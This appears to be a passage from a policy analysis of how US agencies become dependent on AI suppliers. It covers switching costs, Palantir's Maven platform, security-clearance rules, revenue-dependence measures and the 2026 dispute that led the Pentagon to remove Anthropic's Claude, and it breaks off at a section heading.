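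Corvid is also in a weaker position than before. Serving the agency costs it $1.4 million a year, and it can't sell the tuned model to anyone else, so it would accept $1.5 million rather than lose the customer. Competition had held the price near $2 million, but now both sides are better off renewing at any price between $1.4 million and $3.2 million, and the final price depends on their bargaining. A longer renewal would narrow the range, because the $1.2 million spread over three years is only $400,000 a year.

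Because the government can terminate a contract at will, a supplier has less reason to make specialized investments unless the government pays for them up front. The right to terminate can therefore help keep the relationship easy to end, but it may also lead to a less useful product.

A general chatbot has the lowest asset specificity of the products an agency might buy. Staff who use it to summarize documents would have to change only a few prompts and habits, and the developer can sell the same model to other customers. In the example, switching might cost $50,000 instead of $1.2 million, which would leave Corvid little room to raise its price. Once security officials have approved two chatbots on the same portal, switching between them is close to the swap that takes minutes.

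A government-tuned model such as Claude Gov is harder to replace because a new developer can use the agency's data and test questions but has to repeat the tuning. In February 2026, a Pentagon official conceded that Anthropic's rivals were "just behind" on specialized government applications, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). The gap existed partly because Claude had been on classified networks for longer, so it was likely to shrink as rivals gained access.

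An agency depends most on a system built around its own data, because replacing it can mean redoing every layer at once. The main example at the Pentagon is Maven Smart System.

### The structure of Maven Smart System

Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, the drone-footage program that Google decided in 2018 to leave. Palantir now supplies the software, which combines intelligence and military data on a digital map. According to CSIS, US Central Command's version drew on 179 separate data sources in 2024, and the number has since risen considerably.

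Separate computer-vision models scan drone and satellite images and video for possible targets and mark them on the user's screen. The user can then compare available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order an attack and watch the result without leaving the system. Stanley said staff previously needed eight or nine systems for this work and moved information between them by hand.

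Maven uses language models such as Claude through another layer, Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform. The platform has separate tools for analyzing documents, building AI assistants, and creating automated functions without writing code. Each tool sends requests to a language model, which Palantir gets from another company. Until 2026, Claude was the only language model that Maven used on classified networks.

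Palantir describes its software as compatible with many models. Its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with "no operational impact" (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). He said that users building applications could now choose models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models, which customers can run on their own computers. Palantir has a commercial reason to make the change sound easy, since Sankar credited its growth to customers' ability to switch models. But a source told Air Force Times in March that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven, which contained prompts and workflows that its makers had created with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code.

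Still, Palantir could do that work without disconnecting the data sources or changing the map that users see. Replacing Palantir itself would be a much larger job. A new supplier would have to reconnect the data, rebuild the targeting and planning tools, and get approval for the whole system. The military would also have to retrain Maven's users, who reportedly numbered more than 20,000 in May 2025. CSIS estimated about 80,000 a year or so later, but it extrapolated that figure from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

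The deeper lock-in is therefore with the platform, and it is growing. Defense One reported in September that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems and was expanding from intelligence and operations into logistics, supply chains and budgeting. As the military retires other systems, it has fewer to fall back on. The Marine Corps has also ordered its units to use a new reporting app that runs inside Maven, according to DefenseScoop.

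The Pentagon has mostly treated dependence as a problem with models. Michael promised that the department would never again rely on a single one, and it has been adding model suppliers. But it has also committed itself further to one platform, Maven. On March 9, 2026, six days after the formal decisions against Anthropic, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a regular place in the defense budget. Feinberg wrote that this would provide "stable funding", according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The department then requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system in fiscal year 2027.

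There is a reasonable case for using a common platform. It lets the department change models more cheaply, and supporters argue that it modernizes the military faster than building new systems from scratch would. *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* (2026) explained that critics worry about relying on one company for critical data. Maven can take in other companies' software, which may limit Palantir's control over what the system does. But those tools would then work through Palantir's platform, so adding them could make the platform even harder to remove.

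### The Army's agreement with Palantir

The Army's purchasing shows that, on paper, a platform can be easy to leave. In July 2025, the Army combined 75 contracts for Palantir's software into one agreement lasting up to ten years, with a ceiling of $10 billion (U.S. Army, 2025). Palantir had been the prime contractor on only 15 of them. Other parts of the Defense Department can also buy through the agreement.

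Under its consolidated software deal with Palantir, the Army has to pay only a guaranteed minimum, which it did not disclose. Breaking Defense's *Army consolidates dozens of Palantir software contracts into one deal* (2025) quotes Danielle Moyer, a senior Army contracting official, as saying that the Army could "come off it without any repercussions" if a better deal or competitor came along. The Army can also order individual products instead of a complete package.

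Moyer's description fits the legal obligation but doesn't cover the cost of replacing the software. Nextgov's *The Army’s giant data deal with Palantir is a harbinger* (2025) reports that the Army already used it for its intelligence data platform, its Vantage analytics system and many smaller projects. The agreement makes leaving easier in one way, because the Army no longer has to search through 75 contracts to find out what it buys from Palantir. But the discounts grow with volume, so moving some of the work to a competitor could raise the price of what remains. The U.S. Army's *Smarter Acquisition* estimates that the first group of enterprise contracts, including those with other suppliers, could save up to $5.3 billion over their lifetimes.

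### What auditors found about software lock-in

The Pentagon had trouble switching software suppliers well before it bought frontier AI models. GAO's *DOD Software Licenses* (2023) examined how license terms affected the department's use of cloud computing. GAO interviewed officials from the Army, Air Force and Navy, which had the largest cloud budgets, and from six computing projects of various sizes, chosen mostly at random. The sample was too small to represent the whole department, and GAO did not ask the software companies for their views.

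All three services and two of the six projects reported problems with restrictive terms. Some companies charged extra to run their software on another company's cloud, or allowed only certain clouds. One required the department to buy the same licenses again before moving its software to the cloud. Another sold the original licenses cheaply and then charged much more for additional ones, as Williamson's account would predict once a customer has committed itself.

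Officials could not say how much most of these practices had cost, and the audit gives few figures. One project team spent more than eight months finding another agreement to avoid a restriction. One part of the department faced a unit price of more than $385, instead of $0.19, if it bought certain licenses through another existing agreement. That is about 2,000 times as much, but GAO did not report how many licenses the buyer needed, so the total could be small.

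The finding most relevant to Maven came from a project that had encountered no restrictive terms. Its team told GAO that the project was so large, and so closely fitted to its cloud provider, that switching would be prohibitively expensive. Better license terms would not have solved that problem, but they can help with others. In a later review of six civilian agencies, GAO found one that had to pay a contractor to regain ownership of its own data when the contract ended.

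The teams on four of the six defense projects reported no restrictions, mostly because they had designed their projects for the cloud from the start instead of moving older software there. That is encouraging for new AI systems. But none of the six teams had both fully analyzed the risk and planned how to reduce it, and none knew of any department guidance on it.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon write such guidance. The department agreed and planned to publish it by the end of September 2024. In January 2025, it postponed publication to the end of June 2026. GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

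## Closing out cleared staff and classified facilities

After an agency replaces a model, the old supplier may still have employees with security clearances, a locked room and a store of classified files. The supplier can close all this down fairly quickly, but getting it back could take most of a year and can't start until an agency or a cleared contractor asks for it.

### How a company gets in

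The main rule for companies that handle classified information is the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (32 CFR part 117). A company can't apply for its own facility clearance and needs a sponsor, either an agency that wants its work or a contractor that already has a clearance. For most defense contractors, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) then decides whether to grant the clearance.

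For a facility clearance, DCSA looks at who owns and runs the company more than at its buildings. The senior manager, the security officer and the official responsible for insider threats all need personal clearances. DCSA may also require clearances for other people with influence over the company, such as a majority shareholder, or let the board formally exclude them from classified information.

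The company must also disclose its foreign owners, debts and income. If a foreign investor has too few votes to elect a director, a board resolution may be enough to deny the investor access to classified information. A foreign owner with control may have to hand its voting rights to cleared US citizens. The company must report significant changes as they happen, which could burden an AI developer that raises money often. In March 2026, contractors asked DCSA for more than the current 30 days to report changes, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *NISPPAC Public Meeting Report* (2026).

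Each employee needs a background investigation, a favorable decision, a signed secrecy agreement and a need to know the particular information. A company may request clearances only for the people its contracts require, and the rule forbids building up "a cache of cleared employees".

A company needs separate approval to store classified material on site. It must have approved safes, a vault or a specially built room, often with a monitored alarm, and DCSA must authorize any computer system before it handles classified data. Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide for cleared employers, cites a GAO count of about 5,000 cleared facilities, 40% of the total, that hold no classified material. Their staff can work at government sites instead, as OpenAI's engineers do inside military units.

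The government pays for the investigations, and the company pays for everything it needs to comply, including any secure rooms. The rule sets construction standards for these rooms but gives no typical cost.

### How long it takes

| Step | Latest figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| New Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee | 243 days | Average of all cases |
| New Secret clearance for a contractor's employee | 197 days | Average of all cases |
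| Investigation only, high-risk jobs, including Top Secret | 60 days | Fastest 90% of cases |
| Investigation only, moderate-risk jobs, including Secret | 40 days | Fastest 90% of cases |
| Moving a vetted worker within the Defense Department | Up to 2 days | Same or lower level of vetting |
| Facility clearance | None published | |

The first two figures come from DCSA, as reported by the trade site ClearanceJobs. The next three come from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for the third quarter of fiscal year 2026. DCSA's average for a Top Secret investigation alone is 97 days, compared with the council's 60, partly because the council's figure leaves out the slowest tenth of cases. None of these numbers is very reliable. GAO found flaws in 86% of the timeliness statistics it checked for one quarter of fiscal year 2024, according to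 *Why a Cleared Req Sits Open for 90 Days*.

Some employees can start sooner because DCSA can grant temporary eligibility, normally for up to a year, if nothing adverse has turned up. Temporary eligibility can cover Top Secret information, but agencies decide separately on access to the most sensitive intelligence.

According to Jones, DCSA says it is "unable to provide a timeline" for facility clearances. *A Guide to Facility Security Clearances*, from ISI, a firm that sells compliance services, estimates several months to a year. Jones also reports that DCSA returns 67% of applications as incomplete, so paperwork probably accounts for some of that time.

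Anthropic's experience gives a rough idea of how long the whole process takes. The company began building the partnerships and approvals for government work in 2023, according to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), and announced its classified partnership with Palantir in November 2024. The estimate is rough because some of that time presumably went into the product, and because Palantir already had approved systems to run it on.

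### When the last classified contract ends

The company first debriefs everyone who no longer needs access and records each debriefing. It must keep reporting adverse information about those employees as long as they remain eligible for a clearance.

The company then returns everything the government supplied and everything it was due to deliver. It can keep copies for two years, under the same protection as before, unless the agency objects. To keep them longer, it has to give a reason, for example that they contain its own patentable data or would help its research. If the agency refuses, the company must destroy the copies or return them. A subcontractor makes its request through the prime contractor.

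Some records are kept longer. Fort Meade Alliance's *Records Retention Requirements* (2024), an industry handout, tells contractors to keep the audit trails of classified computer systems for five years.

A facility clearance has no expiry date. DCSA can end it once the company no longer needs access, after consulting the agencies involved, or the company can ask to give it up. A defense contractor between contracts may therefore keep its clearance for a while, but it can't count on that. The NRC's rule for nuclear licensees, *§ 95.53 Termination of facility clearance*, is stricter and requires a clearance to end when the licensee no longer needs it.

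If the facility clearance ends, the company loses its two-year right to keep copies and must return or dispose of all its classified material as instructed. A company that still wants its files therefore has reason not to hurry to give up the clearance.

An employee can remain eligible for a clearance after losing access to classified information. The company can restore access for an employee who has stayed, without a new investigation, if the employee is still eligible, the last investigation is current and nothing adverse has come up. An employee who left and came back can regain access on similar terms, but needs a new eligibility decision if eligibility lapsed in the meantime. The rule doesn't specify a number of years, but the usual cutoff seems to be two, since a DCSA handbook that Jones cites requires key managers to start again with a new questionnaire if they have gone more than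 24 months without a clearance.

### Model weights, logs and training data

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. No public rule appears to address specifically what must happen to weights on a classified network when the contract ends. The industrial security rule's sections on returning material and securing computer systems don't mention weights. Other defense rules, such as those on cloud services or wiping storage media, may add requirements, but the general rules on classified material already determine part of what must happen to the weights.

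The government can classify only information that it owns or controls, or that someone produced for it. Installing a standard model on a secret network therefore doesn't make the developer's own copy classified. But the developer may be unable to remove the installed copy. Anthropic says it has no "kill switch" for deployed models, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). In that case, only the agency or the company hosting the model could delete the copy, and the license determines whether they must.

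Weights tuned on classified records are harder to handle, because a model can memorize passages from its training data and repeat them. Under the rule, classified information restated "in new form" is still classified, and officials would probably treat the weights the same way. Corvid, the hypothetical developer, could then not copy its tuned model back to its ordinary servers, though it could ask to keep a copy as proprietary data in approved storage. Anthropic mentions a custom version of Claude for classified networks in its complaint but does not say whether it tuned that version on classified data.

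| Material | Likely treatment | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Standard weights | Delete or keep, depending on the license | Agency or host |
| Weights tuned on classified data | Protect as classified, then return, destroy or get permission to keep | Whoever holds a copy |
| Prompts and outputs | Protect at the level of the information they contain | Agency or host |
| Audit logs on the company's classified systems | Keep for five years | Company |
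| Training data from the government | Return, with copies for up to two years if the agency doesn't object | Company |

An agency that wants certainty on the first two rows would have to get it from the contract.

### Whether clearances lock companies in

A company deciding whether to leave classified work should consider the access it would lose and the time it would need to get it back. Money already spent on clearances is no reason to stay, because the company can't recover it either way. The same is true of rent it still owes on a secure building, except for whatever it could save by subletting.

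Corvid, for instance, might have spent $3 million on a secure room and a security team. Its only classified contract is up for renewal, and because the work has shrunk, renewing for a year would lose the company $300,000. The $3 million shouldn't affect the decision. But Corvid sees a 25% chance of winning a larger classified contract that year, which would earn it $250,000 a month in profit. If its access had lapsed, it might start eight months late and miss $2 million. A 25% chance of losing $2 million is an expected loss of $500,000, so Corvid should accept the unprofitable renewal. If the chance were only 10%, the expected loss would be $200,000, and it should decline the renewal.

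Corvid can't keep its clearance just by paying for it, because it has to show a continuing need for classified information. It may therefore have to take a poor contract to stay eligible for a good one, which is the main way clearances tie a company to the government. Large defense contractors are less tied than a startup with one classified contract, because they usually have several classified customers and can drop one while keeping their access through the others.

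The two-year window for reviving individual clearances also reduces the loss. If Corvid keeps its cleared engineers on other work and finds a new sponsor within a year or so, it may need to wait only for the facility clearance, though the engineers may not want to stay that long.

### How this limits the choice of replacements

Under these rules, a supplier can leave within weeks, but its replacement may need months to get cleared. An agency in a hurry will therefore tend to choose a company that already has clearances, even if an uncleared one has a better model.

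The rules allow some shortcuts, although a company still needs a sponsor to use them. DCSA can grant an interim facility clearance at its discretion. It can also grant a limited one for a single contract if the agency explains the compelling need and formally accepts the risk.

The quickest way for a developer to start work may be to avoid needing a facility clearance. If a cleared company installs and runs the model and the developer's staff never see classified information, the developer's contract doesn't count as classified and it needs no facility clearance. With no clearance to close out, the developer can also leave easily. The drawback is that its engineers can't look at classified tasks the model gets wrong, so the agency gets less help.

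An agency could also prepare a second developer in advance. But DCSA turns down sponsorship requests that show no genuine need for access, so the agency would have to give the standby supplier some classified work. The Pentagon's agreements with eight companies in May 2026 may serve this purpose if they lead to such work. Having several developers with current access would help the government leave any one of them more than a faster termination process would.

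### Where cleared staff go

Cleared employees can usually change jobs faster than their employers can switch to new customers. DCSA approves moves within the Defense Department in an average of two days or less. The Performance Accountability Council has no comparable figure yet for the rest of the government, but agencies generally have to accept each other's clearance decisions.

The main obstacle is continuous vetting, a system of automated checks that has replaced periodic reinvestigations. An unresolved alert can stop a cleared employee from moving to a new contract, and contractors told DCSA that they have no reliable timeline for resolving one, according to ClearanceJobs. The number of alerts awaiting a fuller investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026.

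This mobility helps the agency when it changes suppliers. A cleared rival can hire Corvid's engineers and have them working at the same agency again within weeks, but each departure makes it harder for Corvid to return. An engineer or agency official who joins an uncleared developer can't use the clearance there until the company finds a sponsor.

Excluding a company from contracts doesn't automatically end its employees' clearances. Anthropic said in its complaint, filed six days after the formal supply chain risk decisions, that its staff still had theirs. A later report that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA in June suggests that at least some clearances remained valid. That may have changed since the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion in September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

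### Secrecy after the contract

Each cleared employee signs a secrecy agreement with the government that lasts for life unless the government releases the employee in writing. An engineer who moves from Corvid to a competitor can use general skills learned on classified work, but not the secrets themselves. Corvid can't use classified test results to improve its commercial model either, because it may hold classified information only for purposes the government has authorized.

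The company also needs approval before publishing unclassified information about a classified contract. It can usually disclose the contract's existence, general subject and total value, and whether it will lead to hiring or layoffs. A developer that left because it objected to how an agency used its model could say that it had left, but might not be allowed to say what the agency had done.

That restriction still applies if the dispute goes to court. The company can't show classified information to lawyers it hires for the case unless the agency that controls the information authorizes it, and it can't give the information to the court without instructions from that agency or the government's attorney. A developer suing the government for breach of contract would therefore need the government's permission to use classified evidence.

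## Measuring dependence on the money and on the supplier

Losing classified access hurts a company only if it needs the income from classified work. Agencies pay the largest AI developers very little directly, but the government can also affect how much their other customers spend. The government's dependence on a supplier is also hard to judge from spending. When the military was using Claude against Iran, public records showed only about $2 million committed under Anthropic's prototype agreement.

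### What to count

The usual measure of a company's dependence is its direct government revenue divided by its total revenue. This leaves out money that prime contractors pay the company for products they supply to the government. It also leaves out private customers who might leave if the government turned against the company.

Suppose Corvid has grown and now earns $50 million a year. The table shows how many millions of dollars it could lose in each of three situations.

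| Corvid's customers | Revenue | Agencies end their contracts | An order also bars it from subcontracts | A quarter of military suppliers' own business also leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Prime contractors, for government work | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Military suppliers, for their own use | 20 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Everyone else | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 50 | 2 (4%) | 5 (10%) | 10 (20%) |

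Corvid's accounts would probably show only the 4%. A developer may record a sale to a prime contractor as ordinary commercial revenue, and may not know which of the prime's customers use the model. The quarter in the last column is a guess about how nervous customers would be, so it can't be calculated from any accounting rule.

### Anthropic's $200 million ceiling against its revenue

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, made the company's finances public on October 26, 2026. It reported revenue of $16.286 billion for the first half of the year. An amendment a week later reported $16.956 billion for the third quarter, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Revenue for all of 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, according to a Reuters report on an earlier draft of the prospectus,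 cited by Dina (2026) in *'We must pay Google the difference'*.

The prototype agreement has a ceiling of $200 million over two years, so it could bring in at most $100 million a year on average, or $25 million a quarter.

| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Most the agreement could bring in, on average | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, as a full year | About $4,600m | $100m | 2.2% |
| January–March 2026 | $4,731m | $25m | 0.53% |
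| April–June 2026 | $11,555m | $25m | 0.22% |
| July–September 2026 | $16,956m | $25m | 0.15% |

The share fell by a factor of about 15 because Anthropic grew while the contract stayed the same. A percentage from 2025 would therefore be a poor measure of what the company had at stake by the fall of 2026.

Even 2.2% is far too high an estimate. *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), which also draws on the draft, reports that government agency contracts account for less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue. If that share refers to 2025, all of its agency contracts together brought in less than $46 million, under half of what the ceiling implies for this one agreement. The Pentagon actually committed $2 million, which works out to about $1 million a year, or 0.02% of 2025 revenue.

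The under-1% figure may miss some government use. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). An agency that buys Claude through those marketplaces, or uses it within Palantir's software, might not count as having a contract with Anthropic. But the missing revenue would have to be very large for Anthropic to depend on government money as much as a defense contractor does.

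### Palantir and Lockheed Martin

The figures for Palantir come from its 2025 results, and those for Lockheed Martin, the largest US defense contractor, come from its annual report for 2024.

| Company | Period | What counts as government revenue | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | 2024 | Sales to the US government, as prime contractor or subcontractor | 73% |
| Palantir | 2025 | Sales to all governments, including foreign ones | 54% |
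| Palantir | 2025 | Sales to the US government | 41% |
| Anthropic | A full year, probably 2025 | Government agency contracts | Under 1% |

These shares depend heavily on what counts as government revenue. Palantir's changes by 13 percentage points depending on whether foreign governments are included. Lockheed's 73% includes its subcontracts, which a narrower definition would leave out. But Lockheed counts foreign military sales, in which the US government buys weapons on behalf of an ally, under international customers, who provided another 26%. The US government also has a say over most of that 26%, since weapons exports need its approval.

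Lockheed couldn't replace the 73% of its sales that come from the US government with commercial ones, because hardly anyone else is allowed to buy a fighter jet. Palantir has more choice because its commercial business brought in about $2.1 billion in 2025 and was growing quickly, but losing the US government would still have cost it $1.9 billion in revenue. Anthropic could make up the loss of every agency contract within days at its third-quarter rate of revenue, so on direct revenue alone it is about as free to leave as a government supplier can be.

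### Commercial sales that depend on good standing

Hegseth's February 2026 ban on military suppliers doing any business with Anthropic threatened much more than agency contracts. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the Pentagon, so if they had obeyed the order literally, Anthropic would have lost their marketplaces, which account for nearly half of its revenue. At the third-quarter rate, that is roughly $8 billion a quarter, over 300 times the most that the prototype agreement could bring in.

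Some of those customers could have bought directly from Anthropic. But the company also rents computing from the same three firms, and it couldn't serve anyone without computers. This worst case never happened, and Judge Lin later ruled the order unlawful.

The government can also interrupt commercial sales without going through contractors. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department put export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026, and that Anthropic disabled both for every customer to make sure it complied. The department later lifted the restrictions. A measure of dependence based on government contracts would show no effect, even though paying customers had lost access to both models.

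Anthropic's customers can also cut back quickly. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that usage-based sales made up 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026, and that much of the company's revenue comes without long-term commitments. Anthropic's own commitments are much firmer. They had reached about $895 billion by the November amendment, nearly all for computing, and the company must pay for much of that capacity whether or not customers use it. A developer in this position can't cut its costs in line with its sales, so a sudden loss of customers would do more damage than the percentage suggests.

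### What the prospectus tells investors

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the Pentagon dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra protection in their contracts. The draft prospectus also mentioned possible "material revenue losses" from Trump's order and the supply chain risk designation, Business Standard reported. Neither account includes an estimate of sales already lost.

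Anthropic has warned investors that it might continue to face political risk, including selective enforcement or worse treatment in government contracts, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). The filing also mentions the possible return of export controls and an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission. These disclosures don't necessarily mean the company considers the risks likely, since companies list remote risks partly because investors can sue over the ones they leave out.

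Nationalization is an example, which Nolan's article on the risk factors lists with the Pentagon dispute among the political risks. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, thinks the filing may omit the related danger that the government could take the company for much less than its $1.4 trillion target valuation. The Constitution lets the government take private property, including shares, if it pays "just compensation". Porcaro's simplest example is a company with 100 million shares at $2 each, which the government could take over for $200 million. The two articles don't necessarily conflict, since a company can warn of nationalization without discussing the price.

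Investors bought the shares despite the risk of a takeover. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that it had completed the offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in total. Investors may have considered a takeover unlikely, or thought the growth was worth the risk. The Pentagon dispute had not stopped the company from raising capital.

### The losses Anthropic claimed in court

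Anthropic had estimated the damage in March, when it asked Lin to suspend the government's actions. Its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, told the court that the actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by hundreds of millions or even several billion dollars, depending on how broadly customers interpreted them. Paul Smith, its chief commercial officer, said, for example, that one partner had switched to a rival's model, which removed more than $100 million in expected sales, and that the dispute had disrupted talks worth about $180 million with financial companies.

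The government's lawyers mainly argued that possible losses of future business weren't irreparable, meaning that a later ruling could put them right. A court will normally suspend an action before trial only if the harm would be irreparable. *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*, in the Washington Examiner, reports that the lawyers also called Anthropic an "unacceptable risk to national security" in a March filing. Neither argument required the government to show that Rao's numbers were wrong. Lin granted the suspension.

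Smith's examples add up to about $280 million, and part of that was business Anthropic only hoped to win. The higher estimate, in the billions, depended on many customers reading Hegseth's order broadly. Lin suspended the order less than a month after Hegseth announced it, so there was little time for that to happen.

Anthropic's revenue then more than tripled between the first quarter and the third. Its net revenue retention, which compares what existing customers spend with what they spent a year earlier, was about 900% at the end of September, Rijo reports. That figure would be very hard to reconcile with a mass departure of customers. The company may still have lost some revenue, because its revenue might have grown faster without the dispute. But $280 million is less than 1% of the $33.2 billion Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026. The dispute seems to have cost it some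 sales without seriously threatening the business.

That result probably depended on Anthropic's unusual growth and on a quick court order. A developer with flat sales and a few nervous customers might have given in long before a judge ruled.

### How much the government needs a supplier

An agency's dependence is roughly the harm it would suffer before a replacement worked. Suppose the Fleet Repair Agency would need ten months to replace Corvid, and late repairs would cost it $1.5 million a month in the meantime. Leaving would cost $15 million, even if the agency paid Corvid only $3 million a year. With another model already approved and tested, the gap might last a month and cost $1.5 million.

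Public evidence about the Pentagon is much rougher. Fortune (2026) reported that the department said in June 2026 it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. That share is a better measure of dependence than the size of the contract, but it counts every workflow equally, and the remaining workflows could have included the hardest or most important work. Trump had written in February that the government didn't need Anthropic's technology, yet he gave agencies that relied on it six months to phase it out. The phase-out period is a better indication of what officials thought than his statement.

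### The review of SpaceX's contracts

The administration had already looked into cutting off a major supplier during a quarrel. In June 2025, President Trump and SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, fell out over a budget bill, and Trump suggested ending Musk's government contracts to save billions of dollars. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire Dragon, then the only American spacecraft carrying astronauts to the International Space Station, but he withdrew the threat within hours.

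That July, The Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had reviewed SpaceX's contracts for possible waste. A General Services Administration official had asked the Defense Department, NASA and several other agencies to list their agreements with the company and consider whether competitors could do the work. Officials concluded that most of the contracts were too vital to the Pentagon and NASA to cut.

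The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and "most" means the government may have been able to drop some contracts. Agencies that like a supplier also have an incentive to describe it as vital. But other evidence supports the finding. In April 2025 the Space Force assigned SpaceX 28 of 54 planned national security launches. United Launch Alliance, which received 19, had only just gained approval for its new rocket, and Blue Origin, which received seven, was still waiting for approval. The government couldn't have quickly created another company with SpaceX's launch record by spending more.

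SpaceX also depended on the government. In its 2026 prospectus, it described strong relationships with US agencies as critical to its business, Deccan Chronicle reported. Each side could badly hurt the other, which may be why neither carried out its threat.

### Few suppliers and friends in Congress

Much of the defense industry has similarly few suppliers. According to a 2022 Pentagon report on competition, the number of large aerospace and defense prime contractors fell from 51 in the 1990s to five by 2022, and the number of companies making tactical missiles fell from 13 to three. An official unhappy with one missile maker can't easily drop it, because the other two may have no spare factory capacity.

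Congress can also keep work going when the military wants it to stop. The Army planned to stop upgrading its Abrams tanks for several years because it had enough modern ones. Over two years, Congress provided $436 million for upgrades that the Army hadn't requested, according to a 2013 Associated Press report. The money supported a General Dynamics plant in Lima, Ohio, and suppliers in many other states. The company lobbied for the money, and Ohio's lawmakers from both parties had local jobs to protect.

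They had reasons besides jobs. Skilled workers find other work when a plant closes, and restarting production later could cost much of what the pause saved. Congress also controls federal spending, so it was entitled to disagree with the Army. Still, a contractor with suppliers in many districts gives many lawmakers a reason to accept such arguments, whether or not they are sound in a particular case.

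### Whether this protects AI developers yet

In early 2026 Anthropic was easier to replace than SpaceX, although it supplied the only language model Maven had on classified networks. Rivals already had comparable models, and the Pentagon could move most of the work within about six months, whereas a new rocket takes years to develop. An AI developer's advantage on a government network can therefore disappear much sooner than a rocket maker's, especially when rivals want the same customer.

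Developers also lack an equivalent of the tank plant. Anthropic is based in San Francisco and had 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to Nolan's article on its revenue. Few of those jobs could depend on an agreement with $2 million committed. Data centers bring jobs to many districts, but they mostly serve commercial customers, so ending one defense contract wouldn't close them. Senator Warren and others criticized Hegseth's threats, but Congress did not order the Pentagon to keep using Claude.

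In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI regulation. The money was meant to influence the rules for AI, not to save a contract, and it may have made the company a bigger target. Stanciuc quotes the company's admission to investors that its public positions and policy advocacy have attracted "criticism from influential political figures".

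Palantir comes closer to having a traditional contractor's political protection. Maven now has its own place in the defense budget, so congressional committees will decide each year whether to fund it. As more units rely on Maven, more officers will be able to tell those committees what they would lose without it. But Palantir's software business doesn't need factories across the country, so fewer lawmakers have local jobs at stake.

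xAI has a stronger form of protection through its owner, SpaceX. Replacing Grok with another model might be no harder than replacing Claude was. But an official who wanted to exclude the whole company would also have to find another way to launch the military's satellites.

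## The removal of Claude from the Pentagon in 2026

Anthropic had no rockets or tank plant to protect it from removal when it fell out with the Pentagon in early 2026. By the department's account, removing Claude took a little over seven months, from President Trump's order on February 27 to an official's statement on October 5 that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. Former officials and contractors give a different account of the final weeks, and Anthropic's agreement with the department may still be in force.

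### Why the talks failed

Over the winter, the Pentagon pressed four leading AI developers to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. By mid-February the department was considering dropping the company, although an official told Axios that this would require an "orderly replacement". But a day later, Axios cited a source who said that senior defense officials had been frustrated with Anthropic for some time and welcomed the chance for a public fight.

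The Pentagon and Anthropic were closer to agreement than their language suggested. According to CBS News' *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*, the Pentagon argued that the contract didn't need to mention mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons because the law already banned the first and its own policies restricted the second. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, offered to acknowledge those laws and policies in writing. Anthropic rejected the offer because it thought the accompanying legal language would let the military disregard the limits.

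Anthropic had a point about autonomous weapons, since a department can rewrite its own policies. Michael also expected Anthropic's limit to matter, even though the Pentagon claimed it was redundant. The military wants to give more autonomy to swarms of armed drones and underwater vehicles, and he said he needed a partner for that work who wouldn't "wig out in the middle", SecurityWeek reported. His worry was reasonable, because a supplier that objected halfway through a weapons program could set it back badly.

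The surveillance dispute was about data that the government can buy. Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* cites a source who said Michael was on the phone offering Anthropic a deal as Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the designation. The deal would have required Anthropic to allow the collection or analysis of Americans' data bought from data brokers, including their locations, web browsing and personal finances. Much of that is legal, so a contract that banned only illegal surveillance would have permitted it. OpenAI had to close the same gap in its contract a few days later. The Pentagon answered that "mass surveillance" has too many gray areas for the military to argue each case with a private company.

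### The order and the war

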